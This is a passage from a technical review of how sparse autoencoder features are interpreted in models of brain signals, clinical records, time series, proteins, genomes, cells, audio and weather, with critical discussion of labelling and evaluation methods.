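The ratio averages over the whole dictionary, so it can't identify an alpha feature. Cao and colleagues therefore selected the features that responded most specifically to full-strength alpha removal and examined them on unedited recordings. These features had an average correlation of −0.073 with the share of alpha power. Their average absolute correlation was 0.143, compared with 0.101 for other features that were active equally often. The selected features were somewhat related to alpha but were not simple alpha detectors.

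*Beyond Black Boxes* used a different source of labels, which was what the animals were watching. Researchers had recorded calcium signals, which reflect the activity of neurons, in the visual cortex of mice watching gratings that moved in eight directions at five frequencies. Each SAE feature could therefore be mapped across the 40 combinations to show which gratings went with high activation, without anyone having to interpret a calcium trace. The median SAE feature was active for 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for the model's original dimensions.

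However, the maps use the model's predictions of the grating rather than the grating shown. The model identified the direction correctly only about 45% of the time, and slightly less often with the SAE inserted. Keeping only confident predictions probably helps, but the maps still describe how a feature relates to the model's output. For example, a feature that contributes to a mistaken prediction of 90 degrees would look like a feature for 90 degrees.

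### Intensive-care records

Yeo and colleagues made features easier to read by changing the SAE. Each of its 1,280 features has a short list of variables and up to four bell-shaped windows in time. These show a reader which part of a patient's record to examine. They trained the SAE on five kinds of model that predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or a stay of more than a week. The data came from the databases MIMIC-III (28,626 intensive-care episodes) and MIMIC-IV (46,140).

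A language model then labelled each feature using the episodes that ranked highest for it, along with the feature's variables and windows. Features associated with high mortality included patterns of respiratory failure and of shock that required drugs to maintain blood pressure. Four clinicians rated 30 labels for plausibility, and the mean ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. The ratings didn't test whether the labels predict activations on new patients, so a label such as "worsening kidney function" could be rated plausible even if the feature doesn't follow kidney function.

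Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the features help to explain individual predictions. A language model wrote one explanation from the labelled features and another from a standard method that scores each entry in the record by its importance. In 50 comparisons with one such method, Integrated Gradients, a language-model judge preferred the feature-based explanation for its use of concepts 33 times and the other 15 times. The clinicians' majority votes also favoured the feature-based explanations. But when the researchers removed the labels, the features no longer clearly beat the standard method, so much of the advantage came from the words that the language model had supplied. They acknowledge that such a model can write a fluent explanation from any source.

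Some of the features' coherence also comes from the design. Training included a penalty that pushed each feature towards variables from one clinical system, such as the heart or the kidneys. Without the time windows and this organisation, a measure of how well each feature kept to one system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, with little effect on how well the features accounted for predictions. So the design makes the features readable, but the underlying model may not divide its information by organ system.

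### Does a forecasting model need an SAE?

The case for using an SAE depends on the model storing more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested whether this holds for PatchTST. The test used a single-layer version, which forecast nearly as well as the published three-layer model on several standard benchmarks, though less well on road traffic. The SAEs took their input from the layer's feed-forward part, which had between 32 and 256 neurons. Each SAE had half as many features as there were neurons, the same number, or four times as many.

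If many concepts shared the neurons, a larger dictionary should separate more of them and preserve the forecasts better. Yıldırım replaced the neurons' activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the forecast error on eight benchmarks at four forecast lengths. The largest dictionary reconstructed the activations more accurately than the smallest, but their forecast errors differed by only 0.214% on average.

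Yıldırım then multiplied the activations of the ten most active features by five, which had a modest effect on the forecasts. They moved by about 0.031 on average and 0.061 at most, in units of each variable's standard deviation. For comparison, the model's average error on the shortest weather forecasts was 0.199.

These results are good evidence that strong superposition is unnecessary for such benchmarks, and Yıldırım claims no more than that. They don't show that the neurons are easy to interpret, because a model with 32 neurons can represent ten concepts without superposition and still spread each concept over several neurons. An SAE might help separate the concepts, but Yıldırım didn't compare the top samples of features with those of neurons. For a network this small, it would be reasonable to try interpreting the neurons first.

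Large models pretrained on many kinds of series may be different. Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* that they used SAEs to find sparse features matching coherent temporal patterns in such a model. This suggests the features can be meaningful, but doesn't establish that the model needed superposition to represent them.

### Synthesised time series

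Truong and colleagues also applied gradient ascent to their EEG network, starting from random noise and penalising abrupt changes and large values. They made 20 samples for each sex and examined their spectra. The samples for "male" had a clear peak at 7–8 Hz, while those for "female" did not. The real recordings also differed between the sexes at 5–8 Hz.

In *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024) developed a method for series with one variable, called Sequence Dreaming. They applied it to the two output neurons of a network that detects engine faults from 500 consecutive sensor readings. Instead of making the activation as high as possible, they chose a target value $a^*$ and searched for a series $s$ with $m$ points that minimised

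$$\frac{|a(s) - a^*|^2}{|a^*|^2} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{m} |s_i|^{\alpha} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} |s_{i+1} - s_i|^{\beta} + \frac{\lambda_3}{m-1} \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} |s_{i+1} - s_i|.$$

The first term brings the activation $a(s)$ close to the target. The term with $\alpha$, which Schlegel and colleagues set between 4 and 6, keeps values from becoming extreme. The last two terms penalise differences between neighbouring points. The final term is an average, so its weight doesn't depend on the length of the series. During the search, they also blurred the series, kept its values within limits and added random noise when progress stalled. They usually started from a real sample whose activation was close to the average. They had to search over many settings because the results were very sensitive to them.

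Penalties on differences between consecutive values can remove the pattern a feature responds to. With $\beta = 2$, a single jump of 10 adds 100 to the sum, while ten steps of 1 add only 10. If a feature responded to sudden level shifts, the penalty would favour a gradual slope, and a reader might conclude that the feature detects trends.

Without penalties in the loss, the search produced extreme activations. Adding penalties for size and differences lowered the activations but left the series noisy. Sequence Dreaming produced smoother series that differed visibly between the two classes. An earlier method by Ellis and colleagues, which changes the frequencies of a signal instead of its individual points, produced series that looked plausible but tended to be periodic.

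Schlegel and colleagues also measured how far each series lay from real data, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the real data and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. It counts standard deviations from the mean while allowing for correlations between variables. They computed it once for the network's activations and once for the series themselves. Each cell gives the values for the two classes:

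| Series | Distance of activations | Distance of series |
|---|---|---|
| Most distant real sample | 5.18 / 4.61 | 55.5 / 33.9 |
| Ellis and colleagues' method | 1.36 / 1.38 | 23,842 / 54.3 |
| No penalties in the loss | 13.9 / 137.7 | 653 million / 75 million |
| Sequence Dreaming, aimed at the class average | 1.63 / 1.32 | 124 million / 56 million |

The series from Sequence Dreaming produces activations typical of its class, but its values are millions of times further from the average than those of any real sample. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the network has learned abstract patterns, and they conclude that this distance is a poor way to compare the series directly.

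Correlations between neighbouring readings may explain why the distances are so large. Suppose two neighbouring readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.999. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so a difference of 0.5 is 11 standard deviations from normal. Few people would notice it on a plot of 500 points.

Anyone can see when a synthesised picture of a dog has too many eyes, but few people know what a healthy engine's sensor trace should look like. A synthesised trace may seem realistic only because the penalties made it smooth, and real mechanical signals can be rough. An engineer who knows the machine could judge better, and comparing the spectra of real and synthesised signals could also help. But a method that works on frequencies will tend to do well on a spectral comparison whether or not it has found what the network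 detects.

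## What do top-activating samples show in proteins, genomes and cells?

Biological samples are as hard to interpret by eye as sensor readings, but biologists have spent decades labelling them. Public databases record what many proteins do, where viruses have inserted their DNA into bacterial genomes, and which genes work together. Researchers usually interpret a feature by comparing its activations with these records, so the interpretation depends on what the records contain.

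### What a sample looks like

Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. A feature of the protein language model ESM-2 can activate on one letter but not the next. Amino acids far apart in the string may touch once the chain folds, so a pattern that is obvious in the three-dimensional structure may not be visible in the sequence.

DNA is written in four letters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion of these letters from many kinds of organism. The DNA of a virus inside a bacterial genome can be 44,000 letters long. Printed at 60 letters per line, it would fill more than 700 lines, and nothing on the page would mark where the viral DNA begins.

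For a cell, the sample is a list of genes and how active each one is. The list has no natural order and can contain thousands of genes. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, studied two models of such data, scGPT and scVI, representing each whole cell as one vector. A feature's top samples are therefore whole cells, and ten cells of the same type from the same tissue share hundreds of active genes.

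To find out which genes matter, they took a cell $x$ that strongly activates feature $j$ and a very similar cell $x'$ that does not activate it. They then replaced the level of one gene $g$ at a time:

$$a_g = z_j(x) - z_j\big(x \text{ with } x_g \text{ replaced by } x'_g\big).$$

A large $a_g$ means that the activation depends on that gene. The method can miss genes that substitute for each other. If either of two genes is enough to activate the feature, replacing only one doesn't change the activation, so neither gets a high score.

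In a blinded study, an immunologist examined 20 features and 20 neurons from each model, with the ten top cells and the gene scores for each. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but neither the immunologist nor an automated comparison with known gene pathways could interpret nearly half of the features. Claye and colleagues suggest that some of these may reflect biology that nobody has described yet. Another expert might have recognised a different number. For proteins, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports that interpreting individual features still relies heavily on manual analysis.

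### Matching features to annotations

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, replaced most of this reading with a calculation. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each of the six layers of a small version of ESM-2. They then took 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, whose entries mark which parts of a protein form a binding site, a structural motif or a functional domain. This gave them 433 concepts to compare with each feature, in four steps:

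1. Rescale the feature so that its highest activation is 1.
2. Choose a threshold (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8) and count the feature as "on" at every amino acid above it.
3. Compare those amino acids with the ones that Swiss-Prot assigns to the concept, and compute an $F_1$ score.
4. Keep the threshold with the best score, and count a match if $F_1$ exceeds 0.5 on both halves of the data.

The second half is important because each layer has about 22 million combinations of feature, concept and threshold, and some will score well on one half by luck.

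Adams and colleagues scored whole proteins, but Simon and Zou scored single amino acids, which creates a problem. One of their features is active on just two positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It is never active anywhere else, so its precision is perfect. But the relevant domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covers only 1.1% of it, and the ordinary $F_1$ would be 0.02. They therefore counted recall by domain:

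$$P = \frac{\text{active amino acids inside the concept}}{\text{all active amino acids}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{domains with at least one active amino acid}}{\text{all domains}}.$$

The feature finds two positions in every domain tested, so its recall rises to 1, and so does its $F_1$.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched at least one concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. Together, the features matched up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. Simon and Zou also shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds were active on a particular type of amino acid. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, but features for single amino acids can arise without that learning.

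Simon and Zou matched 2,548 features but only 46 neurons to concepts in the best layer, and they regard this gap as strong evidence of superposition. The gap is smaller in proportional terms, because a layer has 10,240 features and only 320 neurons, so about 25% of features matched, compared with about 14% of neurons. Simon and Zou also counted a neuron as "on" only at high values, so they would have missed one that turns strongly negative whenever a concept is present.

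The threshold for a match is fairly low. A feature that is active in every domain needs a precision of only one third to reach an $F_1$ of 0.5, so nearly two thirds of the amino acids that activate it can be outside the concept. "Interpretable" here means that a feature's activations overlap substantially with a labelled category, which is weaker than saying that the category explains them.

### When the label is only the closest entry

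A match identifies the closest concept in the database, but the feature may be broader or narrower than that concept. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched TonB-dependent receptors, which are barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membranes of bacteria. The first has an $F_1$ of 0.998 and is specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, are also active on other barrel-shaped proteins. If the last one has a recall close to 1, its precision is about 0.44, so more than half of its activity falls outside the receptors. "Beta barrel" would describe these two features better, but a researcher who looked only at the matched label would not learn this.

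*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) reports a more extreme case. It compared 40,960 features of a larger ESM-2 model with 270 motifs, which are short functional patterns. One feature matched 17 motifs, each with an AUROC above 0.9, and all 17 lie at the same end of the protein chain. The feature was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end but in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so position alone doesn't explain the matches. The feature may represent something these motifs share, but a list of its top proteins could suggest any one of the 17, depending on which came first.

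An intervention can sometimes separate features that look alike. Simon and Zou tested six features that someone who saw only the highlighted letters could have called "glycine", after the amino acid. Three of them were active mainly where glycine recurs at every third position, as it does in collagen. When the researchers hid one amino acid in a short sequence and turned up these three features on a glycine three places earlier, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Turning up the other three, which were ordinary glycine features, changed the prediction only at the position where they were turned up.

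### Features without a match

Simon and Zou estimate that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features across layers. The others may represent unnamed biology, biology missing from the database, part of a familiar pattern, or nothing useful, and we can't tell which from the lack of a match.

Missing labels are the easiest to check. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. The apparent error was a missing label in Swiss-Prot, which made the feature's measured precision slightly too low. Simon and Zou found a similar gap for another enzyme domain. These selected examples don't show how many apparent errors are real.

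Databases are also small compared with the number of features. Hou and colleagues report that the main collection of short motifs in complex organisms contained only about 350 by 2025, because identifying each one takes slow experimental work. In their SAE, 6,421 features were active in coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, but only 146 features matched a known motif at their threshold. Some of the others may be undiscovered motifs. However, about 400 features were easy to describe without being discoveries, because they were active almost entirely on one type of amino acid.

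A feature may also represent only part of a known structure. *Weird features in protein LLMs*, a LessWrong post, examines a different protein model, ESM-C, in which every seventh amino acid of a long helix has a similar representation. An SAE might split such a helix among several features. A feature that marked every seventh position would have a recall of about 0.14 if counted by amino acid, which would limit its $F_1$ to 0.25. Counting by domain, as Simon and Zou did, would still find the match. The post also warns that a regular pattern in the activations may only reflect repetition in the protein, since even a model that had learned nothing would represent two identical stretches in the same way.

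A protein that produces unusual activations in a model may already be in sequence databases. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey tested this on about 600 proteins of unknown function from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, using ESM-2's activation vectors without an SAE. About 90 of the proteins lay far from any protein of known function, often in small clusters, as undiscovered families would. A search of all known sequences found near-identical entries for 94% of the 600. In 82% of these cases, the matching entry had no known function either.

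Only 32 proteins had no relative by sequence, and only seven of those were among the 90 the model had placed far away. Lindsey predicted the structures of the 32 and found no new fold. Six resembled known structures, and the others were too short or did not fold clearly. A feature active on such proteins would have no match in Swiss-Prot, even though biologists may have catalogued them many times without learning what they do.

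### Combining databases, structures and descriptions

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) combines three checks to identify which features are coherent enough to label proteins.

The first compares each feature with more than 20 sources of annotation, some of which arrange their labels in a hierarchy. It can identify concepts that Swiss-Prot does not list, as well as features broader than any specific label, since these may match a higher category. It can't identify a concept that is missing from all of the sources.

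The second check aligns the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature is active. If the regions have the same shape in many proteins, the feature is consistent even if the shape has no name. The check also works when two sequences have changed so much that they no longer look alike. It is less suitable for features that mark disordered regions.

For the third check, a language model writes a description of the feature. The description can combine information that no single label contains, such as a protein family and a position within it. Simon and Zou had already tested this approach on 1,200 randomly selected features. For each feature, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins from across the activation range, including some with zero activation, along with the proteins' database entries. Claude used its description to predict the feature's highest activation on other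 proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values, and a feature's correlation depended only weakly on how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

That result suggests that many unmatched features are not random. But Claude predicted one number per protein, so a description could score well by naming the right protein family without identifying the part of the protein that activates the feature. Claude also had the database entries for the new proteins, and would have had much less information about a poorly studied protein.

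With the full pipeline, Silberg and colleagues found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape. They also looked at proteins known only from DNA collected in bulk from microbial communities. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) marked consistently similar structures in these proteins, and the researchers used them to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to ones that biologists have characterised. A shared shape is a good reason to suspect a shared function, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

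### Evo 2's feature for viral DNA

Some phages insert their DNA into the genome of the bacterium they infect, where it is called a prophage. Evo 2's developers associated one SAE feature, number 19746, with prophages across many bacteria and related microbes. The SAE takes its input from the model's layer 26 and covers both simple organisms such as bacteria and complex ones such as animals, according to its download page, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*.

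One way to find such a feature is to start from the concept instead of from each feature's top samples. *Contrastive feature search* describes the method. The researcher collects a set $P$ of sequences with the concept and a set $N$ without it, and ranks features by

$$c_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} z_j(s) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s \in N} z_j(s),$$

where $z_j(s)$ is the average activation over the sequence. The subtraction removes features that are active on both sets. Without it, a search for protein-coding DNA in *E. coli* might return features for bacterial DNA in general. But the subtraction can't remove a second difference between the sets. If every prophage in $P$ is also a piece of DNA that can move between genomes, and nothing in $N$ is, the top feature may represent mobile DNA.

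*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested feature 19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. Its activations clearly marked the prophages in some genomes, but in others they were noisy throughout or occurred at scattered sites unrelated to prophages. A list of the strongest activations could have hidden this variation, since it might come mainly from the genomes where the feature works well.

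They scored predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ are the correct positive and negative predictions, and $FP$ and $FN$ are the false ones. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0. After the researchers smoothed the signal and merged nearby detections, the feature averaged 0.636. A small neural network that they trained on Evo 2's activations to recognise viral DNA scored 0.680. The best traditional tool, geNomad, was 0.11 higher than that.

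The feature did quite well, given that it is a single number from an SAE trained without prophage labels. However, the smoothing and merging contributed to its score, and the average is a poor guide to how it will perform on a particular genome.

Testing on whole genomes also made a large difference. On a set in which half of the DNA fragments were viral, Evo 2's classifier had scored 0.966. Prophages make up a much smaller part of a real genome, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. An invented detector shows the effect:

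| | Half of the fragments viral | 3% of the fragments viral |
|---|---|---|
| Viral fragments detected | 97% | 97% |
| Bacterial fragments wrongly flagged | 3% | 3% |
| Flagged fragments that are viral | 97% | 50% |
| MCC | 0.94 | 0.68 |

In the benchmark, the false alarm rate was also two to ten times higher on whole genomes, because they contain bacterial DNA that resembles viral DNA. So a feature that looks precise on a balanced set of examples can be much less useful in a search.

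Some apparent false alarms might be undiscovered prophages, just as some of Simon and Zou's turned out to be missing labels. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unlabelled regions that at least two of the benchmark's models had flagged. They judged only 22 (7%) to be likely phage DNA and another 92 possible. The other 191 had only a weak phage signal, were probably not phage, or were other kinds of mobile DNA.

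Published collections can make features seem to match known concepts more often than they do. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that correspond to known genomic concepts, ranked by how accurately they identify those concepts in bacterial genomes. This makes good features easy to find, but it leaves out the features that matched no known concept.

### Gene themes and gene regulation

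In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared features from two models of single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives their activity as numbers. Unlike Claye and colleagues, Kendiukhov encoded a separate vector for each gene in a cell, so the top samples for a feature are genes. Kendiukhov kept the 20 genes with the highest average activation for each feature.

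Many of these lists have an obvious theme to a biologist. One begins with MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, which are all active in dividing cells. Kendiukhov compared every list with five databases of gene functions, pathways and interactions. If a database covers $N$ genes and a pathway contains $K$ of them, the probability that a random list of 20 includes at least $x$ genes from the pathway is

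$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{20} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{20-i}}{\binom{N}{20}}.$$

Suppose $N$ is 10,000 and $K$ is 100. A random list would contain 0.2 pathway genes on average, and the chance of five or more is about one in 800,000. Finding five would therefore be strong evidence of a link, even after correcting for the thousands of pathways tested. But the other 15 genes could have nothing to do with the pathway, so a match doesn't mean the pathway describes the whole list. The matched features in Geneformer had nearly eight database terms each on average.

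| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used to train the SAEs | 2,000 from one leukaemia cell line | 3,000 from immune, kidney and lung tissue |
| Features that were ever active, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features matching a database, by layer | 45–59% | 29–34% |
| Median ablation specificity | 2.36 | 0.98 |

Between 29% and 59% of features therefore matched, depending on the model and layer. The difference between the models is hard to interpret because the cells and SAE sizes also differed. Kendiukhov also found that at least 95% of Geneformer's unmatched features tended to be active together with matched ones. As Kendiukhov acknowledges, this is weak evidence that the unmatched features are meaningful, since each layer had only 6 to 12 groups of co-active features and nearly every feature belonged to one.

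For the last row of the table, Kendiukhov set 50 matched features in each model to zero, one at a time, and compared how much the model's output changed for genes in the feature's theme and for other genes. In Geneformer, the typical change was more than twice as large for genes in the theme. There was no difference in scGPT, but Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same placeholder value in that test, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT.

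A feature's top genes can share a theme even if the model has not learned how genes control each other. Suppose genes B, C and D are all active in dividing cells, but a transcription factor (a protein that switches other genes on or off) controls only B and C. A model can learn that the three are active together and develop a feature that ranks all of them highly. "Cell division" would correctly describe this feature. But to represent the mechanism, the model would have to distinguish B and C, whose activity should change when the factor is removed, from D, whose activity need not change.

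Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's features reflect gene regulation, using cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene. The test covered 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors, with 20 cells for each gene. Suppressing a gene significantly changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. If the features reflected regulation, those that changed when a transcription factor was suppressed should be linked to the genes it is known to control. This was true for only 3 of the 48 factors (6%), well below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

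Training the SAE on a single cell type might have caused the poor result, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of tissues. The number rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three was among the five, which suggests that most of these successes were due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself has learned which genes occur together but very little about which genes control which.

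The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. On average, only 2.5 features changed per suppressed gene, which left few chances to find a link, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Both SAEs had the same design, and another design might have separated the targets better. The cells came from a real experiment, so the model's input already included the effects of the suppression. The test shows how features respond to those effects without requiring Geneformer to predict them. Kendiukhov did not run the test on scGPT.

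Protein features have performed better when tested against experiments. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* used features matched to annotations such as "ATP binding site" to study mutations that change one amino acid. Proteins lost more function in laboratory measurements when the mutation reduced such a feature's activation at more positions, although the SAEs had not been trained on those measurements. The features are therefore useful for predicting damage, but ESM-2 could produce the same result by detecting that a sequence no longer resembles working binding sites, without representing how the protein binds ATP.

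## Does the method work better when samples can be heard or drawn as maps?

Sensor traces and protein sequences are hard to interpret by eye. This could be because they are not images, or because people can't perceive their patterns in any form. Sound and physical simulations help to separate these explanations. Most people can recognise a drum in a recording, which is not an image, but they may see nothing they can name in a picture of a simulated fluid.

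### Playing the samples

Audio models divide sound into positions often only about 20 milliseconds long, which is too short to identify an instrument from, so researchers score and play whole clips. A listener then has to work out which part of the clip activated the feature. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, Sadov marks that part with a bar on the clip's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. An SAE on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, had only 200 features, but these included features for the sounds "m" and "ch" or "sh", and one for the boundaries between words.

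The scoring rule also needs to suit sound. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. They multiplied a feature's mean activation over a clip by its coverage, the share of positions where it is active:

$$r_j = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}\right)\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[z_{t,j} > 0]\right).$$

Suppose two ten-second clips have 500 positions each. A feature has an activation of 40 at 25 positions in the first clip and 0 elsewhere, and an activation of 2 at every position in the second. Both means are 2, but multiplying by coverage gives scores of 0.1 and 2. The rule ranks clips higher when the sound continues. With this rule, the system's feature names matched a dataset's sound labels with an $F_1$ of 0.60, compared with 0.42 for the mean alone and 0.45 for coverage alone.

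The rule works less well for brief sounds. If a door slam activates a feature at 50 for ten positions, the clip scores 0.02. A clip where the feature is faintly active at 0.2 throughout scores 0.2, so it ranks above the slam.

Experts also listened to the top clips for 50 randomly selected concepts. They rated the system's names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on the model's original activations. However, the system had named only the 5,000 features with the most coherent top clips, so the ratings don't apply to a typical feature.

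### Music

In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) trained 40 SAEs on two sizes of MusicGen, a model that generates music. They used about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, and ranked clips by mean activation.

The filter kept features that were active in 1% to 25% of the validation clips. Of about 1.1 million features across all the SAEs, 4,697 passed (roughly 0.4%), and half of those that passed came from a single SAE on an early layer. Any non-zero activation counted as active, so a feature that responds strongly to harpsichords and faintly to a third of all music would fail.

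The researchers named some of the remaining features by ear, including ones for taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others, such as a feature for a single sustained note on any instrument and one they called "electronic beeps and boops", had no standard name. Listeners, like people looking at images, can notice what the samples share before they can name it.

Listening to ten clips for each of 655 features would take about 18 hours, so Singh and colleagues automated most of the labelling. Google's Gemini model proposed labels from a feature's top ten clips, and a set of music classifiers supplied tags. Eighty people then heard three clips per feature and chose the best label from a list. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. These scores, like the clinicians' ratings of intensive-care features, don't show whether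 a label predicts activations on new samples.

To test whether the features affect the output, the researchers steered MusicGen by adding a feature's decoder direction to its activations while it generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They counted an improvement if an audio-comparison model scored the result as more similar to the feature's top clips than the unmodified output was. Steering produced an improvement for 15% to 35% of features, depending on the SAE, and for 268 of 1,071 overall. This is weak evidence, because a change with random effects might raise the similarity about half the time. The low rate may mean that steering at full strength often damaged the music.

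A listening test gave better evidence. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and picked which of three outputs best matched an example of the target sound. They chose the output steered with the feature 66 times out of 100, and chose the unmodified output and one steered by an equally large random direction 17 times each. The features came from the 50 most steerable, so the test shows that some features control audible properties of the music, but not how many do.

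Researchers can also measure sound instead of listening to it. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict acoustic properties from SAE activations on compressed audio. The classifiers identified the correct pitch, out of 66 options, 75% to 87% of the time. For timbre, which they approximated by average frequency and divided into 20 levels, accuracy was only 17% to 46%. Listeners use timbre to tell a harpsichord from a drum, so a property can be easy to hear even when a simple measurement of it is hard to predict from the features.

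### Speech and everyday sounds

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT, a model that learns from speech by predicting hidden segments. Each SAE had 6,144 features, and the training data covered speech, music and environmental sounds. Much of their evidence comes from labels, classifiers and interventions, so it doesn't depend on what anyone hears in the clips that activate a feature most strongly.

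They report that more than half of the features remain consistent across random seeds. A feature counted as consistent if a feature in the other SAE was active at much the same positions: the positions where both were active had to be more than half of those where either was. The detailed results for HuBERT vary widely:

| HuBERT layer | Speech | Environmental sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
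| 4 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

Only three of the 15 figures are above 50%, all from the later layers. The figures for environmental sounds may be low partly because a feature that is never active on those recordings can't have a match. The comparison between seeds covers HuBERT, so it doesn't show that Whisper's features are stable.

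The researchers used labelled recordings to find features for particular sounds. One HuBERT feature detected whispering with an $F_1$ of 0.6, and both models had features for laughter. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds, although people recognise both easily.

The researchers also tested how many features they had to remove before a classifier could no longer recognise the spoken letter "A". Removing the 1,152 most informative features, or 19%, almost entirely erased the letter, while the classifier still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% of the features were gone. The paper's statement that erasing a concept requires removing 19% to 27% of features comes from this test of one letter in recordings of five speakers. The number also depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 3% to 6% of the features was enough.

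One or two features were enough to recognise a vowel. So even if a feature's top clips all contain "A" and its description is correct, hundreds of other features could also carry information about that sound.

The strongest practical result concerns Whisper's tendency to detect speech in recordings that contain none. A classifier identified the 100 features most associated with these errors, and the researchers shifted those features' values while the model ran. The average false detection rate on three datasets fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%. The intervention shows that these features jointly affect Whisper's output, but it didn't require knowing what any individual feature represented.

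Automated descriptions worked for some sounds but not others. For each feature, the researchers joined the active moments into two-second pieces, had another model caption them and summarised the captions. The summaries identified ringing alarms, birdsong and guitar playing, but a feature for the sound "ba" was described as "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mainly from music and environmental sounds, so it missed a detail that a person could have heard. Whether a pattern can be perceived therefore depends on who or what interprets the samples, as well as on the type of data.

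### Weather on a globe

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with its own activation vector. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on these vectors, mainly at the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers. Their main examples come from an SAE with 4,096 features, 32 of which are active at each point.

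Each feature produces a map for every time-step. The map includes places where the feature is inactive, so a viewer can see whether it misses a storm. MacMillan and Ouellette looked for features whose average activation over the globe rose and fell daily or yearly, and compared their maps with known phenomena:

- Features 1710 and 1437 follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast receives no data on sea ice.
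- Feature 3614 resembles the belt of heavy rain near the equator, and feature 2359 is active in especially dry ocean regions.
- Feature 655 seems to follow surface heating in deserts and moves with the seasons.
- Feature 356 is active over rainforests, first in one region and then in another as daylight reaches them.

The sea-ice maps are suggestive, but other quantities near the poles also follow the seasons, and MacMillan and Ouellette claim only a correlation. When they trained an SAE on a version of GraphCast with random weights, its features also had daily and yearly cycles, and most were active in particular regions. A seasonal map of one part of the world may therefore reflect the weather data rather than anything GraphCast has learned. However, the trained model's features matched atmospheric phenomena more closely.

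Maps can also reveal features that have little to do with the weather. Some features followed the structure of GraphCast's mesh, which is obvious when their average activation is drawn on a globe but would be much harder to notice in a list of coordinates.

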